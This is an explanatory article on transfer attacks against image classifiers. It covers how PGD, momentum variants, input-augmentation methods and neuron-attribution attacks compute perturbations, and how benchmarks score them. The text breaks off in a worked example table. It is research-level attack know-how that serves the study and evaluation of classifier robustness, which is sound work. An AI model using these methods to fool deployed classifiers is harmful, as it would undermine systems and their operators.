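# Which gradient-based attacks transfer best between image classifiers, and why simple ones such as PGD often rank near the top

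## What is a transfer attack, and how is its strength measured?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. A transfer attack tries to make one classifier, the target, err without access to its inner workings. The attacker uses another classifier, the surrogate, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) the attacker can inspect. The attacker computes a small change to a picture that makes the surrogate err, then sends the changed picture to the target without further changes. Often the target errs too.

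Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, catalogue more than a hundred algorithms for computing that change. Dozens are claimed to transfer better than projected gradient descent (PGD), one of the simplest methods in use. PGD ranks near the top in one comparison across three datasets, but close relatives of it rank near the bottom in large benchmarks. Some of that gap may come from how the attacks are scored.

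### Adversarial examples and the gradient

Such a picture is called an adversarial example, an input that differs slightly from one the classifier labels correctly and that the classifier gets wrong, although a person would label both the same. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which includes photographs that look unaltered but that AlexNet, an early deep network, all labels as "ostrich".

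A picture contains thousands of numbers, so finding the right change by trial and error would be very slow. Attackers use the gradient instead. A network is trained to reduce its loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training calculates how the loss responds to each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the loss responds to each pixel value. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which has one number for every red, green and blue value in the picture. To increase the loss, the attacker raises the values where the gradient is positive and lowers them where it is negative.

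Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method:

change = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights, J the loss and ε the size of the step. Every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, depending on the sign of the gradient. PGD and related attacks repeat smaller steps of this kind.

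Goodfellow and colleagues use a simple linear model to explain why a barely visible change can fool a classifier. The model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m and every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by ε·m·n. This change grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still moves by only ε. Random noise of the same size changes the sum very little, because its effects cancel out on average. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough for the same method to work.

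### The budget and the goal

An attacker with no limit could swap in a different picture, so every experiment sets a perturbation budget. The usual budget caps the change to each pixel value at ε, written ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. Digital images commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers give ε as a fraction of 255. A budget of 16/255 allows all the values to change at once, each by up to 16 steps in either direction.

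Older results often measure the size of the change differently. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) used the root mean square change over the whole image. Its attacks on single ImageNet models left other models with between 5% and 39% accuracy, but the changes averaged about 23 steps by that measure. A 16/255 budget allows at most 16, so these results aren't directly comparable with results obtained under that budget.

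An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it returns a specific wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are far harder to transfer. Liu and colleagues found that untargeted examples transferred easily between ImageNet models, but targeted examples made with the single-model methods of the time almost never caused another model to return the chosen label. The dispute over PGD concerns untargeted attacks.

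### Why attackers need a surrogate

Computing the gradient means working backwards through the network's layers, which requires the weights, so attackers can't do it if a company keeps its weights secret. They can still query the target by submitting slightly different pictures and watching how the answer changes. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) reports that an attack that sees only the returned label typically needs thousands of queries to find a small change that fools the target. The operator can limit these queries or notice them.

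A surrogate avoids most of this, provided that the target makes the same mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues found that networks can share mistakes, though they had started from the supposition that the exact change that fools a network is an accident of one training run. They took pictures of handwritten digits that fooled one small network every time and fed them to five others. Error rates on the others ranged from 2% to 87.1%, depending on the pair of networks. Some examples also carried over between networks trained on entirely separate sets of pictures.

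How well an attack transfers depends on which two networks are used and on which of them the attack is computed. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one, meaning a network trained on attacked images to resist them. Examples computed on the ordinary network produced 19.6% error on the adversarially trained network, while examples computed on the adversarially trained network produced 40.9% error on the ordinary one.

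An attacker can train a surrogate or download one. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) sent 800 queries to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, trained a simple model on the answers, and crafted adversarial inputs against it. Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.19% of these inputs and Google's 88.94%. In *PUBDEF*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) assume an attacker who downloads public models for the same task and can neither train a network nor query the target at length. That assumption fits the many practical settings where a failed attempt gets the attacker caught, but it leaves out anyone willing to pay for a private surrogate.

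### The three datasets

Most of the evidence comes from three collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, with 10,000 of them for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but in 100 classes. The version of ImageNet that became the standard contest set has 1,000 classes, roughly 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Its images vary in size, so experimenters shrink them to a common one, often 224 by 224 pixels.

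| Dataset | Image size in pixels | Colour values per image | Classes | Customary budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 100 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 after resizing | 150,528 | 1,000 | 16/255 in transfer benchmarks |

These budgets are conventions, and researchers don't always follow them. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) uses 10/255 against CIFAR targets. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues use 16/255, following common practice, while Maho and colleagues use 8/255. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also uses 16/255 on ImageNet but describes it as high.

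### Counting successes

Most studies measure the strength of a transfer attack by its success rate or by adversarial accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the target mislabels, and adversarial accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly. The two add up to 100% over the same set of images, so a stronger attack has a higher success rate and a lower adversarial accuracy.

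Classifiers also mislabel some clean images, and a raw success rate counts those errors as successes. Sitawarin and colleagues report that the best adversarially trained ImageNet network of the architecture they used labels 63.0% of clean images correctly, so an attack that left every image unchanged would have a 37% success rate. Their strongest transfer attack cut the network's accuracy to 36.2%, a raw success rate of 63.8%. Assuming that the images originally labeled wrong stayed wrong, the attack succeeded on about 43% of the images the network had labeled correctly (26.8 of 63.0 percentage points).

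In the same results, PubDef, the defence that paper introduces, still labelled 63.0% of images correctly under the strongest of 264 transfer attacks. The adversarially trained network happened to label the same share correctly with no attack at all. Raw success rate, which counts every mislabelled image, is therefore 37.0% in both cases.

For a single target, this floor mostly preserves the ranking of attacks, since every attack's score includes the same images that the target misclassifies without any attack. But it makes the attacks look more alike than they are. If one attack breaks 2% of the correctly labelled images and another breaks 6%, the second succeeds three times as often, but on a target with 37% clean error their raw scores would be about 38% and 41%. The formula that Wang and colleagues give for their benchmark divides by all attacked images, without excluding those the target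 already misclassified.

Researchers have two ways to exclude errors that a target makes without any attack. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, count only the images that each target classified correctly before the attack. The stricter option is to test only on images that every model in the experiment classifies correctly. Liu and colleagues chose 100 such images for five models, and Maho and colleagues chose 100 for 48 models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses 500 per evaluation. This option tests every target on the same images, but an image that 48 networks all recognise is probably easy, and the results may not hold for harder ones. With only 100 images, each one also changes the success rate by a percentage point, so small differences between attacks mean little.

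Maho and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that a success rate doesn't measure how much change an attack needed. Fooling a very robust surrogate takes a large change, which will fool a weak target almost regardless of its direction. They instead take only the direction from the surrogate and find the smallest step along it that fools the target. They then place the result on a scale where 1 matches an attack with full access to the target and 0 matches one that relies on queries alone. A bad enough surrogate scores below zero. I think this is a more informative measure of whether the surrogate gave a useful direction, but few of the published rankings use it.

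### Average surrogate or best surrogate

An attack's success rate varies with the surrogate, so the last choice is how to combine these rates into one number. This choice can reverse a ranking. The average measures how well the attack does when the attacker picks a surrogate at random, while the highest rate measures how well it does when the attacker knows which surrogate works best against the target.

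The table below gives invented success rates for two attacks against one target, measured on images that the target classified correctly before they were altered.

| Invented example | Surrogate 1 | Surrogate 2 | Surrogate 3 | Average | Best surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 30% | 30% | 33% | 31% | 33% |
| Attack B | 5% | 10% | 60% | 25% | 60% |

Attack A scores higher on average, 31% to 25%, but attack B scores much higher if the attacker can choose to use only surrogate 3, and both results are valid.

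A more generous scoring rule lets the attacker choose a new surrogate for each picture and counts a success if any of them works. The invented table doesn't show which attack would win under that rule. If attack A fools the target on the same pictures whichever surrogate it uses, its total stays at 33%, but if it fools the target on different pictures each time, its total rises to 93%. Attack B's total can only fall between 60% and 75%, so attack A could win despite mediocre results with every surrogate, provided its successes hardly overlap.

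A similar reversal happens with real detectors. Mamede and colleagues trained 60 networks to spot deepfakes, which are faked or manipulated images of people, and attacked them within a budget of 8/255. They compared AutoAttack, a standard bundle of methods, with CW-EOT, which computes its gradient over slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled copies of the image. Averaged over all the other detectors as surrogates, CW-EOT succeeded on 19.52% of images and AutoAttack on 7.21%. With the best surrogate for each image, AutoAttack did slightly better, 91.90% to 90.01%. When the researchers then excluded any surrogate that shared the target's architecture or had been trained on all of the target's manipulated images, CW-EOT again did better, 62.59% to 29.71%. These detectors are two-way classifiers of faces, so the figures won't carry over to CIFAR or ImageNet, but the reversal doesn't depend on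 anything specific to faces.

An attacker who gets no feedback from the target can reach the best-surrogate score only by luck. Maho and colleagues propose a way to choose a good surrogate with only a few queries to the target. Sitawarin and colleagues cite that work in support of their own rule, which scores a defence by whichever pair of surrogate and algorithm is most effective against it. Choosing the best surrogate separately for each image requires even more knowledge.

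Wang and colleagues do neither. Unless they note otherwise, they compute every attack on one surrogate, a ResNet-50. This keeps the comparison simple but ties it to one network. In the invented table, a benchmark built on surrogate 1 would put attack A ahead six to one, while one built on surrogate 3 would put attack B ahead by nearly two to one.

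## How do PGD, momentum and input augmentation work?

Nearly every attack in these rankings runs the same loop. It computes the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the current image, uses it to take a small step, and clips any pixel value that falls outside the perturbation budget. The loop typically runs ten times. Some attacks change where they compute the gradient, some also use earlier gradients, and AutoPGD adjusts the step size during the run. Neuron-attribution attacks use the same loop but target the surrogate's internal features instead of its loss.

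In the formulas below, x is the clean image, xₜ the image after t steps, α the step size and T the number of steps. ∇J(xₜ) is the gradient of the loss at xₜ, with the correct label and the surrogate's weights held fixed.

### From one step to many

Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) measures the slope of the loss once, at the clean image, and uses the whole budget in a single step based on it. The loss is not linear, so a direction that raises it at first may stop raising it well before a pixel value has moved by 16/255. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) used FGSM to attack Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network, and fooled it on only 72.3% of images even though they had its weights.

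The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes smaller steps and measures the slope afresh after each one:

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ)))

If a value has moved more than ε from the original, Clip sets it back to the limit. On ImageNet, attackers usually split the 16/255 budget into ten steps of 1.6/255, so that α = ε/T. With ten steps, Dong and colleagues fooled Inception-v3 on every image they tried. But these images transferred worse than one-step FGSM images, fooling a second network, Inception-v4, 22.8% of the time compared with 28.2% for FGSM. The success rate on other networks fell gradually as they increased the number of steps from one to ten.

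Dong and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. An attack overfits when it exploits quirks of the surrogate that other networks don't share, much as a network overfits when it learns quirks of its training pictures and then does badly on new ones. Most later attacks are designed to reduce this overfitting.

PGD takes the same steps as I-FGSM but usually starts from a random point within the budget:

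x₀ = x + noise, with each value between −ε and ε

xₜ₊₁ = Project(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ)))

Projection replaces an image outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. When the budget limits the change to each pixel value separately, projection is the same as clipping. If a value starts at 100 and the budget is 16, a step that takes it to 118 ends at 116. Values also have to stay between 0 and 255.

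Researchers disagree about whether PGD must start from a random point. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) includes the random start in its definition. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) lets PGD start from either the clean image or a random point. Under this looser definition, I-FGSM is one setting of PGD, so a "PGD" row in one table and an "I-FGSM" row in another may describe almost the same attack.

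A random start is most useful to someone testing their own model, who can run the attack from many starting points and keep whichever works. A transfer attacker can only check the results on the surrogate, so they never learn which start worked on the target. PGD and I-FGSM both compute one gradient per step.

### Momentum

I-FGSM discards each gradient as soon as it has used it. Momentum PGD keeps a running sum, g, and steps along the sign of that sum. In the version by Dong and colleagues, MI-FGSM, the attack starts from the clean image with g₀ = 0:

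gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ) / ‖∇J(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dong and colleagues divide by this sum because the gradient's size varies between steps, and a single large gradient would otherwise outweigh the others. The decay factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient is kept at each step. The attack is the same as I-FGSM when μ = 0, and it adds up all the normalised gradients so far with equal weight when μ = 1.

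In an image of two pixels with one value each, the normalised gradients at the first two steps might be (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.4, −0.6). If both attacks start from the clean image, they take the same first step and so compute the same second gradient.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Position after both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised gradient | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.4, −0.6) | |
| Plain PGD moves along | (+, −) | (−, −) | (0, −2α) |
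| Running sum with μ = 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.1, −1.1) | |
| Momentum PGD moves along | (+, −) | (+, −) | (2α, −2α) |

At the second step, the gradient for the first pixel turns negative. Plain PGD follows it and returns the pixel to its starting value. Momentum PGD with μ = 1 adds −0.4 to the accumulated 0.5, which leaves 0.1, so the pixel's value keeps increasing. This happens only if μ is above 0.8, because 0.5μ must be greater than 0.4. Dong and colleagues tried values of μ from 0 to 2 and found that attacks on other networks worked best at around 1.

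They explain the gain by arguing that networks draw similar boundaries between classes around a given picture, but that each network also has unusual regions the others lack. In their account, an attack that follows every turn of the gradient easily gets stuck in such a region, while the steadier steps that momentum produces can carry it out. They did find that successive steps point in more similar directions with momentum than without it.

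They also mention a simpler explanation, that steadier steps add up to a larger change. Suppose I-FGSM takes ten steps of 1.6/255, and one pixel's gradient is positive seven times and negative three times. The pixel ends only 6.4/255 from where it began. If momentum keeps every step positive, the pixel moves the full 16/255. Both attacks stay within the same budget, but the second uses more of it. Plain PGD with larger steps would probably close part of this gap, since each pixel would reach the limit sooner. The step size can therefore affect how much momentum appears to help.

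Momentum became well known through a contest that Google Brain ran in 2017 at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Dong and colleagues used it to win both attack tracks, one for untargeted attacks and one for targeted attacks. There was also a defence track. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), by the team that won it, reports 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defence teams. The organisers supplied 5,000 images, set perturbation budgets between 4/255 and 16/255, and ran every attack against every defence.

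Their untargeted entry combined momentum with an attack on eight networks at once, four of them adversarially trained. It averaged the networks' logits (the raw scores a network gives each class before converting them to probabilities). The contest result doesn't show how much each technique contributed, but the team also measured the effect of momentum separately. With three networks as joint surrogates and Inception-v3 as the target, adding momentum raised the success rate from 72.1% to 87.9%.

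### Measuring the gradient a little further on

Momentum PGD already knows roughly where it is heading before it computes the next gradient. Lin and colleagues use this to measure the gradient at a point further along, a trick they took from Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a classic method for speeding up optimisation:

x̃ₜ = xₜ + α · μ · gₜ

The Nesterov version computes the gradient at the look-ahead point x̃ₜ, adds it to the running sum as before, and takes the step from xₜ. The attack can therefore adjust to a change in slope before reaching it, which is meant to help it leave poor local maxima sooner. In the paper's tests, the Nesterov version needed fewer steps than ordinary momentum to reach the same success rate.

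In the two-pixel example, the look-ahead after the first step is half a step in each direction. But a 224 × 224 image has 150,528 colour values, so if the absolute values of a normalised gradient add up to 1, their average is less than one hundred-thousandth. Taken literally, the formula would then move a typical value by far less than one colour level. The look-ahead is large enough to matter only if the code divides by the average absolute value instead of the sum. Momentum PGD doesn't have this problem, because multiplying the running sum by a constant leaves its sign unchanged.

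Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, asked whether the running sum is the best direction in which to look ahead. Their pre-gradient attack uses only the most recent gradient:

x̃ₜ = xₜ + α · (the gradient from the previous step)

The running sum still decides the step. Only the point where the gradient is measured changes, so the attack responds to the local slope and not to the whole history. This attack is called PI-FGSM, but Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark uses that name for a different attack, which spreads any movement beyond the budget to neighbouring pixels.

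Nesterov and pre-gradient momentum both compute one gradient per step. The same 2021 paper introduces a related attack, EMI-FGSM, which takes more computation because it averages the gradients at 11 points sampled along the previous gradient's direction. Many of the newer attacks in the 2026 benchmark also average gradients over points near the current image. Some look for flat regions, where the loss stays high even if the image shifts slightly, on the theory that switching to a different network is a bit like such a shift.

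### AutoPGD and the choice of loss

Croce and Hein built AutoPGD for testing defences with full access to the model, and transfer played no part in its design. They had found that PGD could badly overstate a model's robustness if the tester picked a poor step size. AutoPGD picks it automatically. Each update first takes an ordinary PGD step to a point z, then mixes in a quarter of the previous movement:

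z = Project(xₜ + αₜ · sign(∇J(xₜ)))

xₜ₊₁ = Project(xₜ + 0.75 · (z − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁))

The step size αₜ starts at 2ε, large enough to move a pixel from one edge of the budget to the other. The algorithm may halve it at set checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, the published rule puts these at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores widely at first and makes finer adjustments later. The algorithm halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since then and the step size didn't change at that checkpoint. After each halving, it restarts from the best image found so far.

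AutoPGD carries a quarter of the previous movement into each step, which is a form of momentum, though its memory is much shorter than that of a running sum of gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues include AutoPGD in their comparison but list it as an attack without momentum.

They run it with two different losses. The usual one is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. If z_y is the logit of the correct class and the sum runs over all classes, then

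CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ exp(z_j)

When the network gives the correct class a probability p_y close to 1, the gradient of this loss is close to zero. If the gradient is small enough, the computer rounds it to exactly zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. A network can reach this state just by producing large logits, without being any harder to fool.

Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

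DLR = −(z_y − the highest other logit) / (the highest logit − the third highest)

Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 6 and 2. The DLR loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes neither the predicted label nor the DLR loss, but it brings the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. In one of Croce and Hein's experiments, almost every entry of a CIFAR-10 network's gradient was zero until they divided its logits by a constant.

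AutoPGD is better than PGD with a hand-set step size at attacking a model whose weights the tester holds. With cross-entropy loss and one gradient per step, it beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 defended models, but that test doesn't measure transfer. I-FGSM already fooled its surrogate, Inception-v3, every time, yet its attacks transferred badly. If overfitting to the surrogate is the problem, searching it more thoroughly would not obviously improve transfer.

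### Changing the image before measuring the gradient

Lin and colleagues compare making an adversarial example to training a network, where the surrogate corresponds to the training data and the target to the test data. Attacking more surrogates at once, as the 2017 winners did, can reduce overfitting in an attack, just as collecting more data can in a network. But surrogates cost money to train and may be hard to find.

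Input augmentation imitates an attack on several models but needs only one surrogate. If a transformation such as a small resize barely changes the surrogate's loss, then applying it before the surrogate behaves like using a slightly different network that is about as accurate. Lin and colleagues call this model augmentation. An attack that works on many such variants should depend less on the quirks of any one of them.

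**Diverse input (DI).** Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, pass the image through a random transformation R before computing each gradient:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(R(xₜ))))

With probability 0.5, R enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size below 330 × 330 and places it at a random position on a black 330 × 330 background. Otherwise it leaves the image alone. The transformed image is used only to compute the gradient, so the adversarial image keeps its original size. Xie and colleagues also tried rotation and flipping, but resizing with padding transferred best. Transfer tended to improve further when they transformed the image at every step, but the success rate on the surrogate fell. DI draws only one random version per step, so it needs no more gradient computations than PGD.

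The benefit of input augmentation depends on the surrogate. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that input transformations, usually assumed to help, hurt transfer when the surrogate is adversarially trained, and that resizing causes most of the harm.

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) designed the **translation-invariant (TI)** attack for defended targets in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*. They found that such models often rely on different parts of an image than ordinary networks do, so a change fitted to the regions the surrogate uses may not fool them. TI therefore attacks many shifted copies of the image at once. Shifts of up to k pixels each way give (2k + 1)² copies, or 225 for k = 7, and each would need its own gradient.

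They avoid this cost with an approximation. The gradient for a shifted copy is the gradient measured on that copy, moved back by the same shift. If the gradient measured on the copy is nearly the same as on the original, a single gradient is enough. The attack shifts that gradient in every direction and takes a weighted average, which is the same as blurring it with a kernel W (a small grid of weights):

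xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(W ∗ ∇J(xₜ)))

For example, if five neighbouring pixels have gradients 1, 1, −1, 1 and 1, averaging each with its immediate neighbours changes the middle value to 1/3, so that pixel now moves the same way as the pixels around it. This makes the changes to the image visibly smoother. Dong and colleagues give smaller weights to larger shifts. They use a 15 × 15 kernel against defended models and a 7 × 7 kernel against ordinary networks, which rely on similar regions of the image to one another.

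Dong and colleagues justify the shortcut by showing that the loss hardly changes when the image shifts, but the shortcut relies on a different assumption, that the gradient stays in place when the image shifts. If the loss didn't change at all, the gradient would shift with the image, and shifting it back would return the original gradient with no blur. The blur may still help, for instance because smooth changes work on more networks, but only experiments can show that.

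**Scale-invariant (SI).** Despite the name, Lin and colleagues scale the pixel values here and leave the image's dimensions alone. Each copy is half as bright as the one before, and the attack averages the gradients over m copies:

average gradient = (1/m) · Σ ∇J(xₜ / 2ⁱ), for i = 0 to m − 1

They use five copies, so each step requires computing five gradients. To justify the method, they measured the loss of four ImageNet networks at different brightness levels and found it stable between 0.1 and 1.3 times the original. The fifth copy has 1/16 of the original brightness, or about 0.06, which is lower than any level they tested. It may therefore approximate another surrogate less well than the other four copies do.

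**Admix.** DI, TI and SI all work on a single picture. Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Admix*, add a faint trace of other pictures, on the reasoning that an attack trying to push an image into another class may gain from information about other classes. Each copy has the form

γ · (xₜ + η · x′)

where x′ is a random picture from another class, η is 0.2 and γ takes the five brightness levels that SI uses. The label stays that of the original image. By default the attack draws three other pictures per step and makes five copies with each, for a total of 15 gradients.

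Admix is based on mixup, a training technique that blends two pictures and their labels. Used directly in an attack, mixup lowered the success rate on the surrogate from 100% to 71.8% and hardly improved transfer. Wang and colleagues suspect that mixup adds too much of the second picture and that the blended label points the gradient towards the wrong goal. Admix avoids both problems. With η = 0 it becomes SI, so a combined attack uses one or the other.

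### Combining them, and what each costs

These techniques act at different points in the loop, so an attacker can stack them. Lin and colleagues write out the combination NI-SI-TI-DIM in full, under the name SI-NI-TI-DIM. NI is Nesterov momentum and DIM is another abbreviation for diverse input. Each step runs as follows:

1. Look ahead from the current image along the running sum.
2. Make five copies of that point at different brightness levels, and randomly resize and pad them.
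3. Compute the gradient for each copy and average the five.
4. Blur the average with the TI kernel.
5. Normalise the result and add it to the running sum.
6. Move the current image by α along the sign of the sum, and clip.

NI-Admix-TI-DIM puts Admix's copies in place of the five brightness copies, which raises the cost to 15 gradients per step at Admix's default settings.

| Attack | What it changes | What it is meant to cure | Gradients per step |
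|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One full-size step | Slow searches for adversarial examples | 1 |
| I-FGSM, PGD | Many small steps | The poor fit of one long step | 1 |
| Momentum PGD | Steps along a running sum | Unsteady steps and overfitting | 1 |
| Nesterov momentum | Measures ahead along the running sum | Late reaction to a changing slope | 1 |
| Pre-gradient momentum | Measures ahead along the last gradient | A look-ahead tied to old gradients | 1 |
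| EMI-FGSM | Averages 11 points along the last gradient | Dependence on the gradient at one point | 11 |
| AutoPGD | Adapts the step size; optional DLR loss | Poor step sizes; vanishing gradients | 1 |
| DI | Randomly resizes and pads | Overfitting to one view of the image | 1 |
| TI | Blurs the gradient | Dependence on the surrogate's key regions | 1 |
| SI | Averages over brightness levels | Having only one surrogate | 5 |
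| Admix | Adds traces of other pictures to SI | Lack of information about other classes | 15 |
| NI-SI-TI-DIM | Combines four techniques | Several of the above | 5 |
| NI-Admix-TI-DIM | Uses Admix in place of SI | Several of the above | 15 |

A ten-step PGD attack therefore needs 10 gradients, and a ten-step Admix attack needs 150. Running PGD for 150 steps might not improve its transfer, since I-FGSM transferred worse as its steps increased. An attacker who prepares images in advance can easily compute 150 gradients for each one. The difference matters more in a large experiment, which may have to repeat every attack for dozens of surrogates and thousands of images.

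The same name in the table can refer to different attacks. In the 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues add momentum to augmentation attacks by default, so their DI includes a running sum of gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues list DI, TI and Admix without momentum, and use Nesterov momentum and SI only in the two combinations.

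## How does a neuron-attribution attack work?

A neuron-attribution attack takes the same steps as momentum PGD but replaces the surrogate's final loss with a number computed from one of its middle layers. That layer divides the network into two parts. The early part, h, turns the image x into a list of numbers called features or activations, each of which is the output of one neuron. The later part, g, turns those numbers into class scores, so the whole network is g(h(x)).

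### Why aim at a middle layer

PGD computes its gradient back through both g and h, so quirks of either can shape the attack. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reason for attacking features instead: different networks may have much the same h, in which case an attack can target h's output and ignore g.

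They also measured how much g matters. For ten pairs of VGG-19 networks, they attacked one network with I-FGSM and compared its gradients with the other's. The two sets of gradients grew less alike after the first few steps. Replacing part of the surrogate's gradient through g with the target's own improved transfer markedly, so disagreement between later layers does make attacks fail. They didn't run the same test on h because they assumed, following earlier work, that networks share it.

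Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* that a middle layer is a better target than the first or last layers. In their account, the first layers only build basic features and do not yet capture what distinguishes one class from another, while middle layers already separate the classes and depend less on the network's architecture than the last layers do.

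The simplest feature attack, NRDM (neural representation distortion method), makes the middle layer's output as different as possible from its output on the clean image. But this disturbs features that count against the correct label as well as those that support it. The feature disruptive attack (FDA) treats activations above an average as supporting the label and lowers them, and it raises those below the average, which it treats as counting against the label.

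Neither NRDM nor FDA is reliably better than attacking the final loss. When Wang, Guo and colleagues used VGG-16 as the surrogate, both transferred worse than momentum PGD to all six of the other ordinary networks. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, NRDM did better than momentum PGD on five of six. Attacking a middle layer is evidently not enough without a good way to tell which features matter.

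### FIA: weighting features by their gradients

Wang, Guo and colleagues introduced the feature importance-aware attack (FIA), which gives each feature a weight based on the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to that feature. The weight is positive if raising the feature raises the logit. On a single clean image this gradient is noisy, with large values where there is no object.

FIA therefore makes 30 copies of the clean image, blacks out each pixel with probability 0.3 (0.1 against adversarially trained targets), and averages the gradients. Masking removes fine detail but mostly leaves shapes and textures in place, so the gradients for features of the object should stay similar from copy to copy, while the surrogate's gradients for stray details should cancel out.

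If aⱼ(xₜ) is the activation of neuron j on the current image and wⱼ its weight, the attack minimises

FIA loss = Σ wⱼ · aⱼ(xₜ)

A neuron-attribution attack lowers features that support the correct label and raises those that oppose it. FIA computes its feature weights once, on the clean image, using 30 gradients, and then takes ten momentum PGD steps. The total is 40 gradients, four times as many as ten-step PGD.

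In an ablation, Wang, Guo and colleagues attacked the same features with no weights, with weights from the clean image alone, and with the averaged weights. The averaged weights worked much better in every case. Using VGG-16 as the source model, the full attack fooled Inception-v3 on 95.7% of images, compared with 80.3% for momentum PGD.

### From gradients to attributions

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, argue that a gradient can miss an important feature. The score may have stopped responding to small changes, which are all a gradient measures, even though it would collapse without the feature. This problem is called saturation. Their attack (NAA in their paper, NA in Sitawarin and colleagues') instead estimates how much each neuron contributes to the score as a blank image gradually becomes the input image.

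Let F be the surrogate's output for the correct class and x′ a baseline image, usually all black. A straight path leads from the baseline to the real image:

x(s) = x′ + s · (x − x′), with s running from 0 to 1

With a black baseline, every point on this path is the same picture at lower brightness. Adding up the small changes in F along the path gives the total change:

F(x) − F(x′) = ∫₀¹ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ ds

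The index i runs over the pixel values, and the derivatives are taken at x(s). If the surrogate's score for a black image is near zero, the integral is close to F(x).

The pixels affect the score only through the chosen layer, so the chain rule splits the integral into one part per neuron:

Aⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂aⱼ) · (daⱼ/ds) ds

Aⱼ is the attribution of neuron j. The first factor in its formula is how sensitive the score is to the neuron's activation, and the second is how fast that activation changes along the path. The attributions of all neurons in a layer add up to the same total whichever layer the attacker chooses.

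The attack approximates the integral by sampling points along the path. Zhang and colleagues use 30 points, since more points improved transfer but took more computation. Most of that computation goes into the second factor, because calculating it by backpropagation requires a separate gradient for each neuron. They put the total at nearly a million gradients per sampled point.

They avoid this by assuming that the two factors are uncorrelated along the path. The average of the products then equals the product of the averages:

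Aⱼ ≈ (average of ∂F/∂aⱼ along the path) · (aⱼ(x) − aⱼ(x′))

One gradient per sampled point is now enough for all the neurons. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that the first factor comes from the layers after the chosen one and the second from the layers before it. But both factors change as the picture brightens, so they could easily be correlated. The assumption also isn't needed to save computation, because subtracting the activations at neighbouring points gives every neuron's change in activation without any extra gradients.

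### A worked example

The table shows an invented three-neuron layer and splits the path in half. "Response" means the change in the score per unit of activation.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on the black image | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Activation halfway | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Activation on the real image | 4 | 2 | 2 | |
| Response in the first half | 3 | −1 | 0 | |
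| Response in the second half | 0 | −1 | 1 | |
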